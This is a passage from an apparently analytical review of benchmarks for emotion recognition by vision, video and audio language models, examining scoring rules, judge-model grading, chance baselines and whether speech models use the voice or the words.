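### Emotional images and step-by-step prompts

*AICA-Bench* (She, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a longer prompt helps on emotional images. It ran 23 vision-language models, which take images and text, on 8,086 images from nine datasets. The questions cover both the emotion an image expresses and the emotion it evokes in viewers. A direct prompt asks for a label from a list, while a step-by-step prompt first tells the model to consider colours, objects, the scene and faces. The scores are weighted F1, out of 100.

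| Model | Direct prompt | Step-by-step prompt | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 36.6 | 50.2 | +13.6 |
| LLaVA-1.6-13B | 36.8 | 46.8 | +10.0 |
| Qwen-VL-Plus | 60.0 | 67.8 | +7.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68.1 | 69.3 | +1.3 |
| GPT-4o | 64.4 | 65.4 | +1.0 |
| MiniCPM-o-2.6 | 52.7 | 48.7 | −4.1 |

With the direct prompt, MiniCPM-o-2.6 beats LLaVA-1.6-7B by 16 points, but with the step-by-step prompt it trails by 1.6. The scores of most leading models, though not Qwen-VL-Plus, changed much less between the two prompts, so prompt choice may matter less when comparing strong models.

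In a separate task, the models had to explain why an image evokes an emotion, and most scored far higher on this than on recognising emotions. LLaVA-1.6-13B got 73.6 for explanation and 41.8 for recognition. The researchers infer that models rely more on language habits than on the image. But the two scores aren't comparable, because the explanation prompt already includes the emotion and a judge model rates the reply from 1 to 5. The researchers divide that rating by five, so even the worst reply gets 20 out of 100.

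Their test with masked faces is better evidence about vision. They covered the faces in 500 images, keeping only those in which people could still infer the emotion from the rest of the scene. F1 fell by 11.1%, so the models relied heavily on faces even when the rest of the scene was enough for a person.

### What training on the task changes

Fine-tuning, or further training on labelled examples, removes much of the uncertainty about wording because the model learns the labels and the reply format. *Can Large Language Models Help Multimodal Language Analysis?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares it with zero-shot testing. The paper's benchmark, MMLA, combines 61,016 conversation clips from nine datasets, including MELD and IEMOCAP for emotion, and MOSI and a later version of CH-SIMS for sentiment. It also covers intent, sarcasm, humour and the behaviour of clients and therapists in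 counselling.

The researchers tested each open model zero-shot, after fine-tuning on a single task, and after training on all the tasks together. They used the same instruction template in training and testing, so the fine-tuned models were trained on the exact wording of the test instructions. Fine-tuning improved results substantially, bringing small models close to much larger ones. Training on all the tasks together worked about as well as training on each separately.

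Average accuracy was still below 70%, which Zhang, Li and colleagues take as a sign of how limited the models are. The figure is hard to interpret because it averages over tasks with 2 to 30 labels, but it does suggest that poor prompts explain only part of the errors in zero-shot tests. The rest may come from the models, ambiguous clips or unreliable labels.

MMLA's training and test clips also come from the same collections, so part of the gain may reflect how each dataset was labelled, as it did for the models trained on group photographs.

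### One template for 35 languages

*MMAFFBen* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2025) extends zero-shot testing of sentiment and emotion to 35 languages. The benchmark covers images, text in 34 languages and video in six, and was used to test 20 models. Every prompt consists of a task description followed by the content, with one description per dataset. A model that handles this layout badly may lose points in every language, and the scores don't show whether the cause is the layout or a poor grasp of a language such as Finnish or Arabic.

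MM-InstructEval scores intensity ratings with Pearson's correlation, which measures how closely a model's ratings rise and fall with the human ones. This removes some of the effect of the prompt, so if a prompt makes a model rate every post 0.2 higher, the correlation doesn't change. For sentiment and emotion categories, the benchmark uses macro F1, which does fall when a prompt makes a model label mildly positive posts "neutral".

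### Yes/no questions

Yes/no questions are easy to score, but a model may tend to answer "yes" regardless of the input. If "yes" is the correct answer to half of the questions, a model that always answers "yes" is right half the time.

*EmotionHallucer* (Xing, Liu and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with pairs of questions. One question in each pair describes the emotion or its cause correctly, and the other contains a deliberate error. A model earns a point only if it answers "yes" to the first and "no" to the second. The 2,742 questions cover facts from emotion psychology as well as the emotions in reviews, pictures, speech and video. The pictures come from two Twitter datasets that MM-InstructEval also uses.

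Suppose a guesser says "yes" with probability q, regardless of the question. It gets the true statement right with probability q and the false one with probability 1 − q, so its expected score is

q(1 − q)

This is highest at q = 0.5, where it equals 25%. A model that always answers "yes" has q = 1 and scores 0%, although it gets half of the individual questions right.

Xing and colleagues also report two measures of bias. The yes difference is the number of "yes" answers minus the number of true statements, divided by the number of questions. It is 0.5 for a model that always answers "yes" and 0 for an unbiased guesser. The false positive ratio is the share of a model's wrong answers that are "yes". It is 1 for the always-yes model and 0.5 for the guesser.

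On the part of the benchmark without audio, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, at 51.6%. The last two columns below are calculated from the published scores. If a model judges a share b of the true statements correctly, a share h of the false ones, and both statements in a share p of the pairs, it gives the same answer to both statements in b + h − 2p of the pairs and gets both wrong in 1 − b − h + p.

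| System | True statements right | False statements right | Both right | Same answer to both | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesser, q = 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Always "yes" | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| LLaVA 34B | 50.3% | 59.5% | 10.3% | 89.2% | 0.5% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 83.1% | 41.3% | 29.9% | 64.5% | 5.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 78.1% | 62.2% | 43.0% | 54.2% | 2.8% |
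| GPT-4o | 67.1% | 69.5% | 41.0% | 54.6% | 4.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.3% | 67.0% | 51.6% | 45.2% | 3.3% |

LLaVA scores well below the guesser because it gave the same answer to both questions in 89% of the pairs, sometimes "yes" twice and sometimes "no" twice. In the few pairs where its answers differed, it was nearly always right. Its yes difference is only −0.05, which looks unbiased because the double "yes" and double "no" pairs almost cancel out, so the repeated answers show up in the pair score but not in the overall count of "yes" answers.

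Even the best models often failed to tell the two statements apart. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same answer to both in 45% of the pairs, and about two thirds of those answers were "yes". The models also did better on written facts about emotion than on judging emotions in pictures, speech or video.

Xing and colleagues then tried to improve the results with a longer prompting procedure, in which the model lists relevant cues, makes a prediction, explains it and predicts again. On the perception questions, this raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score from 33.4% to 37.8% and that of Emotion-LLaMA, a model specialised for emotion, from 9.7% to 26.0%.

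Most of Emotion-LLaMA's gain came from agreeing with statements less often. Its accuracy fell from 77% to 46% on true statements and rose from 22% to 63% on false ones. Its overall accuracy on single questions rose only from 49.7% to 54.6%, and its final pair score was one point above chance.

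## MME-Emotion: recognising and explaining emotion in short videos

MME-Emotion, which Zhang and colleagues published at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, grades both the emotion label a model chooses and the explanation it gives. Most emotion benchmarks check only the label, but a model can choose the right label for a bad reason, or describe a clip accurately and still choose the wrong label. MME-Emotion has no human-written reference explanations, so other models grade the explanations, and the scores depend heavily on how they do it.

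### Eight tasks from twelve datasets

The benchmark has 6,500 questions, each about one short clip, across eight tasks and 27 kinds of scene. Zhang and colleagues took the clips only from the test sets of twelve public datasets, including IEMOCAP, MELD, DFEW, MAFW and CAER, to reduce the chance that models had trained on them. This was sensible, but most of the clips had long been public, like MOSABench's Twitter posts, so models may still have trained on them. If the emotion shifted during a longer video, the researchers cut the video into clips with one constant label each.

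Three tasks require the model to identify the main emotion, one in laboratory recordings, one in uncontrolled footage ("in the wild") and one in noisy clips. Two more allow several emotions per clip. Another two require the model to classify sentiment, one on a coarse scale and one on a fine scale, and the last requires it to identify the speaker's intent. Every prompt lists the candidate labels and instructs the model to think step by step.

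The averages below come from the 20-model leaderboard on Zhang and colleagues' project page. The label counts are for each task as a whole. A task that merges several datasets may offer fewer labels on any one question, in which case guessing would do somewhat better than the table suggests.

| Task | Labels | Uniform guess | Average of 20 models | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion, laboratory | 9 | 11% | 20.8% | Audio-Reasoner, 32.6% |
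| Emotion, in the wild | 15 | 7% | 29.9% | HumanOmni, 52.8% |
| Emotion, noisy clips | 6 | 17% | 42.7% | HumanOmni, 68.4% |
| Fine-grained emotion | several per clip | n/a | 20.9% | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 38.6% |
| Multi-label emotion | several per clip | n/a | 31.9% | Qwen2-Audio, 53.5% |
| Sentiment | 3 | 33% | 36.9% | Audio-Reasoner, 62.2% |
| Fine-grained sentiment | 9 | 11% | 11.9% | Audio-Reasoner, 30.5% |
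| Intent | 9 | 11% | 22.0% | Qwen2-VL-72B, 30.7% |

Across all questions, the 20 models averaged 29.4%, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 39.3%. Fine-grained sentiment was the hardest task. The average there was about what guessing would give, and ten models, including GPT-4o at 7.6%, scored below it. Models scored highest on the noisy clips, probably because that task has only six labels.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the low scores on laboratory footage to training mostly on uncontrolled footage. That may be right, but the task barely separates the models. Fifteen of the 20 scored between 19.6% and 24.8%, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and R1-Omni, an emotion model with half a billion parameters. The task has about 500 questions, so each of these scores has a 95% confidence interval of roughly ±3.6 points.

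In the published results for the emotions-in-the-wild task, Video-LLaMA and Video-LLaMA2 have the same reasoning score, average number of steps and average reply length, and their recognition scores differ by 0.1 points. Video-LLaMA2's replies are much shorter on nearly every other task, so its row for this task is probably a copying mistake.

The other problem is the scoring rule for clips with several emotions. A model's score is the share of the reference labels it named, with no deduction for wrong labels, so a reply that listed every candidate would score 100%. Video-LLaVA got 52.7% on the multi-label task, above Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it averaged only 25.8% on the whole benchmark. Its replies on that task were three times as long as usual, as one would expect if it named many emotions.

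### How a reply becomes three scores

Each reply goes through three other models:

1. GPT-4.1 splits the reply into short steps and puts the predicted label in the last one. It sees only the reply, without the question or the clip.
2. Qwen2-Audio, a model that accepts sound, listens to the clip and describes the voice in words. Zhang and colleagues added this stage because they judged that GPT-4o couldn't take in every kind of signal at once.
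3. GPT-4o receives frames from the video, the description of the voice, the reference label and the steps. It marks each step 0 or 1.

The recognition score comes from the last step, and for most tasks it is ordinary accuracy. The reasoning score is the average mark on all the earlier steps. The combined score, which Zhang and colleagues call the Chain-of-Thought score, is a weighted average of the two:

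combined = α × recognition + (1 − α) × reasoning

MME-Emotion sets α to 0.5, so the combined score is the mean of the recognition and reasoning scores. In the clip of the man with the broken mug, a model might reply that he opens a parcel, frowns and laughs, and that the sentiment is therefore negative. GPT-4o would mark the first two steps and the final label correct and the laugh incorrect. The reply would get 100% for recognition, 67% for reasoning and 83% combined. Gemini 2.5 Pro has the highest combined score on the benchmark, 56.0, from published averages of 39.3 for recognition and 72.7 for reasoning.

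The reasoning score is lenient, partly because GPT-4o is instructed to fail a reasoning step only if it clearly contradicts the evidence, so a step that claims almost nothing passes. The printed instruction for GPT-4.1 also includes a worked example that turns specific observations into vague ones. The original reply describes an elderly man in a green shirt with slightly furrowed brows, but the example's steps are to observe the setting, analyse the facial expressions and consider verbal cues, which no clip could contradict. One step mentions "downturned eyes", which are not in the reply.

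Third, Qwen2-Audio is given the correct emotion and asked which features of the audio reflect it, even if the speaker's voice is flat. GPT-4o then uses the description as evidence, so a model that correctly reported a flat voice could lose a point. A neutral request to describe the voice would have avoided this.

### What the human check covers

Five experts marked 373 steps from 100 randomly chosen replies, and Zhang and colleagues compared their marks with GPT-4o's. Cohen's kappa was 0.863, and Spearman's correlation, which compares rankings, was 0.953. These can't both be for individual steps, because when two raters give only 0 or 1, a Spearman correlation that high would mean kappa was almost the same. The correlation presumably compares total marks per reply, so kappa is the better guide to agreement on single steps.

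The 373 steps average 3.7 per reply, close to the 20 models' average of 3.8, which includes the final label. So about 100 of the steps were probably final labels, which are easy to agree on because marking them only requires comparing two labels. Even if every disagreement fell on the other 273 steps, kappa for those would still be about 0.8, assuming that about 60% of them passed. GPT-4o therefore marks much as the experts do. But if the experts followed the same lenient rule, their agreement doesn't show that the rule measures reasoning well.

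The sample is also too small to show whether GPT-4o favours particular models, since 100 replies from 20 models is about five per model.

### The combined score rewards long answers

Some models reply with only a label, even when prompted to think step by step. Their replies contain no reasoning steps to mark, so their reasoning scores are close to zero.

| Model | Average steps | Recognition | Reasoning | Combined |
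|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.1 | 39.3 | 72.7 | 56.0 |
| Audio-Reasoner | 5.0 | 38.1 | 71.6 | 54.8 |
| HumanOmni | 1.0 | 36.0 | 0.3 | 18.1 |
| GPT-4o | 4.4 | 27.8 | 79.8 | 53.8 |
| Emotion-LLaMA | 1.0 | 25.1 | 0.4 | 12.8 |
| AffectGPT | 4.9 | 11.9 | 50.6 | 31.2 |

HumanOmni, a model specialised in videos of people, recognised emotions correctly more often than GPT-4o but came 19th out of 20 on the combined score, while GPT-4o came third. A model that gave the right label every time without explanation would get 50, less than GPT-4o's 53.8. GPT-4o would get 39.9 even if it never chose a correct label. HumanOmni would overtake GPT-4o only if α, the weight on recognition, were above about 0.91.

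The rule is defensible, since the prompt asked for reasoning and HumanOmni gave none. But a user who only needs the label would choose the wrong model if they relied on the combined score.

The same rule undermines one of the paper's main conclusions. Zhang and colleagues report that models whose replies contain more steps generally perform better, and they recommend encouraging deeper reasoning. Across the 20 models, the number of steps has a correlation of 0.92 with the reasoning score but −0.01 with recognition. The first correlation is high mostly because short replies get no reasoning marks. A proper test would compare the same model with and without step-by-step reasoning.

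Researchers still report these scores. *Omni-Perception Policy Optimization for Multimodal Emotion Reasoning* (2026), which trains an emotion model with rewards, uses MME-Emotion as a second test because the benchmark grades both the answer and the reasoning. A training method that only taught a terse model to explain its answers would raise the combined score substantially, even if the model recognised emotion no better than before.

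### Does the judge favour its own maker?

GPT-4o, acting as the judge, gave its own answers the highest reasoning score on the benchmark, 79.8. This looks suspicious because GPT-4o ranks only 14th in recognition. A judge might prefer explanations in its own style, or repeat its own mistakes when it marks the reasoning steps, such as seeing a frown that isn't there.

Other results suggest that any bias is modest and limited to GPT-4o's own replies. GPT-4.1, from the same company, scored 65.2 for reasoning, behind Qwen2.5-VL-72B at 75.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Audio-Reasoner. GPT-4o had the highest reasoning score on only three of the eight tasks, and bias can't explain why it leads by only four points. GPT-4o may simply describe frames well but choose labels badly.

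EmoTrans, the benchmark of emotions that change within a clip, is a second case. Hu and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5 compare each model's explanation with a human annotator's. GPT-5.4 got the highest mark, 85.7, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Flash at 82.7. The win is less surprising here because GPT-5.4 also had the best average on the tasks that need no judge. Three automatic measures of overlap with the human text put Gemini 3 Pro ahead of GPT-5.4, but they penalise correct explanations that use different words, so neither result shows whether GPT-5 favoured OpenAI's model. Having a judge from another company mark the same replies would be a cheap and much better test.

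Training data can also bring a model's style closer to the judge's. *Emotion-LLaMAv2 and MMEVerse* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a training and test collection with about 130,000 training clips from twelve datasets, eleven of which also supplied MME-Emotion. It replaces the older written descriptions with new ones produced by Qwen2-Audio, Qwen2.5-VL and GPT-4o. MME-Emotion also uses Qwen2-Audio to describe the sound and GPT-4o to mark the steps. A model trained on those descriptions would learn to explain emotions much as its graders do, which could account for part of any gain in its reasoning score.

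### Silent clips and spoken sentiment

The GPT and Gemini models received no sound, and they may not have received the dialogue as text either. Zhang and colleagues list text as an input for all 20 models, but their printed prompts contain only the instruction and the labels, with no place for a transcript. Unless the clips had subtitles, these models apparently had to judge emotion from the images alone.

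That would explain the sentiment results. Audio-Reasoner and Qwen2-Audio, which received only the audio, averaged 57.9%, while the eleven models that received only the pictures averaged 38.6%. In sentiment datasets such as MOSI, most of the information is in the words, as ChatGPT's high score from transcripts alone showed. On emotions in the wild, the picture-only models did better, with 31.7% against 25.6% for the two audio models.

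In one example from the paper, a character's voice clearly conveys fear, but Gemini 2.5 Pro was given the clip without sound and got it wrong. Gemini accepts sound, so the error reflects the test setup, although Zhang and colleagues attribute it to the model's inability to process sound and pictures together. MME-Emotion's scores for the closed models are best read as scores for silent video, and they can't be compared fairly with the audio models' scores.

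The seven models that received both sound and pictures averaged only 24.6% in recognition. Six of them have about 7 billion parameters and the seventh has half a billion, so size may matter more here than sound. Some may also have failed to use the labels on offer. AffectGPT, which specialises in emotion and is best known from tests in which models name emotions in their own words, scored 1.8% on intent. Random guessing would score about 11%, so many of its replies probably didn't contain a listed intent at all. AffectGPT's score also weakens Zhang and colleagues' claim that specialists such as AffectGPT and R1-Omni perform comparably to large general models.

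### What people would score

The experts in Zhang and colleagues' study marked replies but did not answer the questions themselves, so the paper contains no human score to compare with Gemini 2.5 Pro's 39.3%. The human ceiling is well below 100% on some tasks. The laboratory clips almost certainly come from IEMOCAP, where individual observers disagreed with the majority label about a fifth of the time. The ceiling could be lower still for mixed emotions and nine-point sentiment.

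EmoBench-M does compare models with people, and it found that people did significantly better. Its design starts from psychology. The psychologists Peter Salovey and John Mayer described emotional intelligence in 1990 as the ability to perceive, understand, regulate and use emotions, and EmoBench-M divides the part it can test into three levels:

- **Foundational recognition** covers naming the emotion in a face, voice or clip.
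- **Conversational understanding** covers emotions that depend on earlier turns of a dialogue.
- **Socially complex analysis** covers cases in which the surface meaning may mislead.

EmoBench-M has thirteen scenarios, about half as many as MME-Emotion, but it groups them into three levels, which makes a low score easier to interpret. For example, the levels distinguish a model that recognises faces well but fails on dialogue from one that fails on both. EmoBench-M scores only the answers, so it avoids the difficulties of marking explanations but misses cases where a model reaches the right answer by faulty reasoning.

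Wu (2026), in *Customizing Visual Emotion Evaluation for MLLMs*, also found a gap between people and the best models on still images. GPT-4o trailed the human average by about 12.6%. That gap is much smaller than one might expect from MME-Emotion's scores, though the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison.

### Emotions that change within a clip

MME-Emotion removes changes of emotion by cutting clips at the point where the label shifts. EmoTrans keeps them and makes them the subject of the test. Three annotators watched about 15,000 candidate clips, and Hu and colleagues kept only those on which all three agreed about whether somebody's emotion changed. In the final set, 707 clips last between two and six seconds. The benchmark has 3,274 questions in four tasks:

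| Task | Questions | Best model | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect whether an emotion changes | 1,000 | GPT-5.4 | 75.4% |
| Name the emotions before and after | 724 | Doubao-seed-2.0-lite | 41.2% |
| Explain the change (marked by GPT-5) | 724 | GPT-5.4 | 85.7 |
| Predict the next emotion | 826 | Doubao-seed-2.0-lite | 36.2% |

GPT-5.4 had the highest average, 49.3%, over the three tasks with right-or-wrong answers. The models tested are newer than those on MME-Emotion's leaderboard, though their makers have since replaced several.

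The detection scores are less impressive than they look, because an emotion changes in most of the clips and a program that always answered "yes" would score up to 72.4%. Nine of the 15 standard models scored below that, and GPT-5.4 beat it by three points, about the size of the sampling error on 1,000 questions. Models probably detect some changes, but accuracy can't show this clearly. Using equal numbers of changing and stable clips, or scoring each kind separately, would fix this.

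Hu and colleagues also stress that models often get one of the two emotions right but rarely both. GPT-5.4 named at least one correctly in 82.7% of cases and both in 46.8%. Its average accuracy on a single emotion is the midpoint of these figures, about 65%. If its errors on the two emotions were independent, it would get both right 42% of the time, slightly less often than it did. The drop from one emotion to two can therefore be explained without any special difficulty with transitions. Agreement among the human annotators drops similarly, with a kappa of 0.893 for the first emotion, 0.857 for the second and 0.750 for the pair.

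Scores for predicting the next emotion are harder to interpret. The model sees the clip only up to the moment the emotion changes, and a neutral face before a surprise party may look the same as one before bad news. Nobody has measured how well people do at this task. The best score is still more than twice the 14% expected from guessing among seven labels.

EmoTrans includes a comparison that MME-Emotion lacks. Hu and colleagues ran three models with and without their "thinking" mode, in which the model reasons at length before it answers. Thinking raised average accuracy by 0.04 points for Qwen3-VL-32B, 0.17 for Gemini 3 Flash and 2.0 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. It also lowered the scores that both Gemini models received for their explanations, with Gemini 3 Flash falling from 82.3 to 64.7. More reasoning did very little for recognition, in line with the near-zero correlation on MME-Emotion.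 Hu and colleagues suspect that the models' main weakness is in perceiving the clip and following it over time.

### Rare emotions and missing frames

Agarwal, Tsaftaris and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?*, tested that suspicion on film clips from MAFW and DFEW. Their test sets had 45 clips for each of eleven emotion classes from MAFW and 100 for each of seven from DFEW, so a model couldn't gain by favouring common labels. They compared general models with two video classifiers, MAE-DFER and HiCMAE, which they trained on the remaining clips.

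Most of the general models did worse than the classifiers. Qwen2.5-VL had a macro F1 of 0.24 on MAFW and 0.46 on DFEW, compared with 0.40 and 0.57 for HiCMAE. Gemini 2.5 Flash was an exception, scoring 0.38 and 0.60 and beating both classifiers on DFEW without any training on the task. The paper's claim that vision-language models do worse than specialist models therefore holds mainly for the open ones, most of which had 7 to 8 billion parameters.

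Agarwal and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that models see few examples of rare emotions in training and replace them with common ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash had an F1 of 0.60 for happiness but 0.26 for disappointment and 0.09 for helplessness. Nobody outside Google can inspect its training data, so they used the frequency of each emotion word in Google Books as a stand-in. Across the eleven MAFW emotions, a word's frequency in English correlated with the model's F1 at 0.79 for Gemini and 0.80 for Qwen2.5-VL.

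The correlation is strong, but it rests on eleven points, and rare words may also name emotions that are harder to see. A helpless face is less distinctive than a happy one. The classifiers, which never learned from text, struggled with the same emotions. HiCMAE scored 0.69 on happiness and 0.04 on helplessness. But their training clips were also unbalanced, so the low scores could reflect either how rare the emotions were in training or how hard they are to see.

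MME-Emotion also notes that models often label disappointment as sadness but seldom the reverse, whereas mere confusion between two similar emotions should produce mistakes in both directions. This suggests that the models are doing more than confusing the two. But a cautious observer would make the same one-way mistakes, because most disappointed people are also a little sad, while many sad people aren't disappointed.

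A training experiment provides better evidence. Agarwal and colleagues retrained both classifiers, and separately Qwen2.5-VL, on about 1,500 clips with equal numbers per emotion. The classifiers had previously been trained on about six times as much data. Predictions became more even and recognition of the rare emotions improved. So models can learn to recognise these emotions to some degree, and the mix of labels in the training data affects which ones they miss. The experiment doesn't establish that the text and images from a model's original training caused the bias.

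Their second explanation is that low frame rates can miss revealing expressions, some of which last only a quarter to half a second. At one frame per second, a half-second expression has a 50% chance of landing on a frame, and a quarter-second one has a 25% chance. At five frames per second, the frames are 0.2 seconds apart, so at least one frame captures either expression.

Agarwal and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-VL and EmotionQwen, a model specialised for emotion, at six rates from one to 25 frames per second. F1 rose between one and five frames per second, then fell, eventually below its level at one frame per second. The researchers conclude that many near-identical frames distract the model from the few that matter.

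They also shuffled the frames. The classifiers lost about 15% of their F1, while Qwen2.5-VL hardly changed on DFEW, from 0.455 to 0.453, and Gemini 2.5 Flash lost about 4%. A model that ignores order can't tell a smile turning into a frown from the reverse, which EmoTrans requires. However, the comparison may exaggerate the difference. If the general models received about one frame per second, they saw only a handful of frames from a clip of a few seconds, so shuffling removed little information about order.

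As a partial remedy, the researchers took four extra frames from each gap between the sampled ones and had the model describe the facial movement in words. They placed these descriptions between the original frames and asked for the emotion. Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy rose from 46.1% to 49.0% on DFEW (20 more correct clips out of 700) and from 27.3% to 30.9% on MAFW (18 more out of 495). Two other models also improved slightly.

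Agarwal and colleagues call this conclusive evidence that the missing frames contain important cues. The gains are consistent with that, but having the model describe a face before it chooses a label might help even without new frames. Asking it to describe only the frames it already had would separate the two effects.

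## LISTEN: whether speech models hear the voice or read the words

Most of the models in MME-Emotion received no sound, but even a model that does receive it may infer the emotion from the words rather than the voice. The lexical cues in speech are the words themselves, such as "furious". The acoustic cues are how the speaker sounds, including pitch, loudness, speed, rhythm, laughs and sighs.

Ordinary speech tests can't show whether a model relies on the voice or the words, because both usually convey the same emotion. Somebody who says "I am so happy" tends to sound happy, so a program that transcribes the sentence and passes the text to a language model can answer correctly without analysing the voice. Many audio language models began as text models and learned to process sound later, which may leave them biased towards words. *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (Chen, Guo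 and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark called LISTEN to measure this bias.

### Four combinations of words and voice

LISTEN has 7,939 multiple-choice questions about clips that average 3.5 seconds. It draws them from eleven older collections and sorts them into four conditions:

| Condition | Questions | Recordings | Label for text only | Label when there is audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral words | 3,428 | Actors reading fixed sentences | Always "neutral" | Emotion in the voice |
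| Matching cues | 3,155 | Dialogue, podcasts and online videos | Emotion of the clip | Emotion of the clip |
| Conflicting cues | 381 | Sarcasm from television shows | Emotion of the words | Emotion the speaker means |
| Wordless sounds | 975 | Laughs, sighs and similar sounds | Not tested | Emotion of the clip |

In the first three conditions, a model answers from the transcript, the audio, or both. In one example, an actor angrily reads the neutral sentence "Kids are talking by the door". The correct answer is "neutral" for the transcript and "anger" for the recording. In another, a speaker sarcastically says "You're right, the party's fantastic", and the correct answer is "excitement" for the transcript and "anger" for the recording.

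In two of the conditions, the correct label depends on whether the model receives text or audio, so its text and audio scores measure different things. Only the matching condition keeps the same label regardless of input type.

### The prediction-marginal baseline

Chen and colleagues report the uniform-guess and majority baselines, and add a third that depends on the model's own habits. The prediction-marginal baseline is the accuracy a model would get if it kept giving each answer as often as it does now, but assigned the answers to clips at random:

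baseline = sum over labels of (model's rate of predicting the label × label's true frequency)

In an invented test, 20% of the clips are neutral, 40% angry and 40% sad. A model answers "neutral" 70% of the time, "angry" 20% and "sad" 10%. Its baseline is

0.7 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.26

If the model's accuracy is 38%, it scores 12 points above what its answering habits alone would produce, so it must be using useful information from the clips. It is still two points less accurate than the majority baseline, which gets 40% by always giving the most common label.

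Cohen's kappa uses the same formula for chance agreement, so readers can also calculate each model's kappa from the published figures. In the invented test, kappa is (0.38 − 0.26) / (1 − 0.26), or 0.16.

### What the models scored

Chen and colleagues tested six models. One, Qwen3-Instruct, accepts only text, which leaves five for the audio tests. The table gives their accuracy in per cent.

| System | Neutral words, audio | Neutral words, both | Matching, audio | Matching, both | Sarcasm, audio | Sarcasm, both | Wordless sounds |
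|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority baseline | 16.9 | 16.9 | 26.5 | 26.5 | 39.0 | 39.0 | 32.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.9 | 41.7 | 37.6 | 40.2 | 36.9 | 42.6 | 15.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.6 | 24.6 | 30.7 | 38.9 | 35.8 | 38.0 | 18.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 34.0 | 19.8 | 36.6 | 38.6 | 38.5 | 39.1 | 22.7 |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 29.3 | 25.3 | 42.4 | 43.1 | 37.4 | 39.1 | 21.0 |
| Baichuan-Omni-1.5 | 16.5 | 15.2 | 36.0 | 36.0 | 36.0 | 36.0 | 22.7 |

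Baichuan-Omni has the same accuracy in the matching and sarcasm conditions for text (31.0%), audio (36.0%), and text and audio together (36.0%), so one set of figures is probably a copying mistake.

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 96.6% on the neutral transcripts alone and 34.9% on the recordings. This contrast is very weak evidence that models depend on words, though Chen and colleagues treat it as a sign that they do. Every reference label in the text-only test is "neutral", so a program that always answers "neutral" would score 100%. A person who read "Kids are talking by the door" would also answer "neutral". Accuracy on this test is the rate at which a model answers "neutral", and the prediction-marginal baseline is the same number, so Gemini 2.5 Pro's kappa is zero.

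The published baselines for the other models are up to 1.6 points below the models' accuracy on this test, although the two should be equal under the formula. Some of the baselines must therefore contain small errors.

### Whether the models only transcribe

The recordings with neutral words allow a fair test of the claim that models transcribe rather than listen. A model that only transcribed would answer "neutral" every time and be right on at most 16.9% of the clips, the share of the most common label.

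Baichuan-Omni scored 16.5%, about what such a model would get. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen2.5-Omni scored twice as high, with kappas of 0.25 and 0.26, against 0.06 for Baichuan-Omni. They clearly picked up some emotion from the voice, though not much. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised 40% of the angry clips and 39% of the sad ones, but only 8% of the surprised ones. It labelled 43% of the angry clips neutral.

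Some of its errors are close to the correct label. It labelled 44% of the surprised clips "happiness", and in one of the source collections, the Toronto Emotional Speech Set (TESS), the actors performed "pleasant surprise".

The best evidence that speech models rely on the words comes from giving them the transcript along with the audio. The words are already in the recording, so the transcript adds no information, and a model that relied on the voice would lose nothing. Qwen2.5-Omni's score fell from 34.0% to 19.8%, and its kappa from 0.26 to 0.09. It recognised 46% of the fearful clips from the audio alone but 14% with the transcript, when it called 68% of them neutral.

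The other models don't show such a large effect. Qwen3-Omni lost four points, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Baichuan-Omni lost about one each, and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained almost seven. The questions also differed between the two tests, which may explain part of Qwen2.5-Omni's drop. Some questions for the combined input ask what emotion the words and the tone convey together, and "neutral" is a more defensible answer to that than to a question about the voice alone.

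In the matching condition, adding the recording to the transcript raised accuracy by 1.4 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2.2 for Qwen2.5-Omni, 2.3 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 4.4 for Qwen3-Omni. These small gains are consistent with models underusing the voice, but the models did not seem to read emotion easily from the words either, since text alone gave only 31% to 39% accuracy. Chen and colleagues checked the match between words and voice for whole collections rather than clip by clip, and many of the transcripts may convey little emotion. For example, "What the hell is this?" is labeled "frustration", but anger or surprise would fit the words equally well.

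The uniform-guess figure for this condition, 6.7%, is also too low. It corresponds to fifteen labels, but the questions offer at most ten options, so uniform guessing would score at least 10%.

### Sarcasm

On sarcastic recordings without a transcript, all five models scored below the majority baseline of 39.0%, the score from always giving the most common answer. With a transcript, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 42.6% and the two Qwen models 39.1%. None of the models demonstrably beat the baseline, because scores near 39% would have a 95% interval of about ±5 points even if each kind of input used all 381 questions.

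Their answers weren't random, though. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on the combined input was 19 points above its prediction-marginal baseline, which gives a kappa of 0.25. From the text it mostly chose labels such as happiness, surprise or neutral, but from the recordings it often chose "ridicule" or "frustration". Chen and colleagues conclude that models detect the sarcasm but can't name the emotion behind it. That is plausible, but the answer options may have helped the models detect it, because in the printed examples "ridicule" is an option only for sarcastic clips.

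The labels are also debatable. The reference label for the line about the party is "anger", but the caption to another example with the same line describes the voice as conveying ridicule. A model that answered "ridicule" would be marked wrong.

Sarcasm on television often depends on the face and the situation as well as the voice. EmoMM, covered in the next section, adds the face to conflicts between words and voice.

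### Wordless sounds

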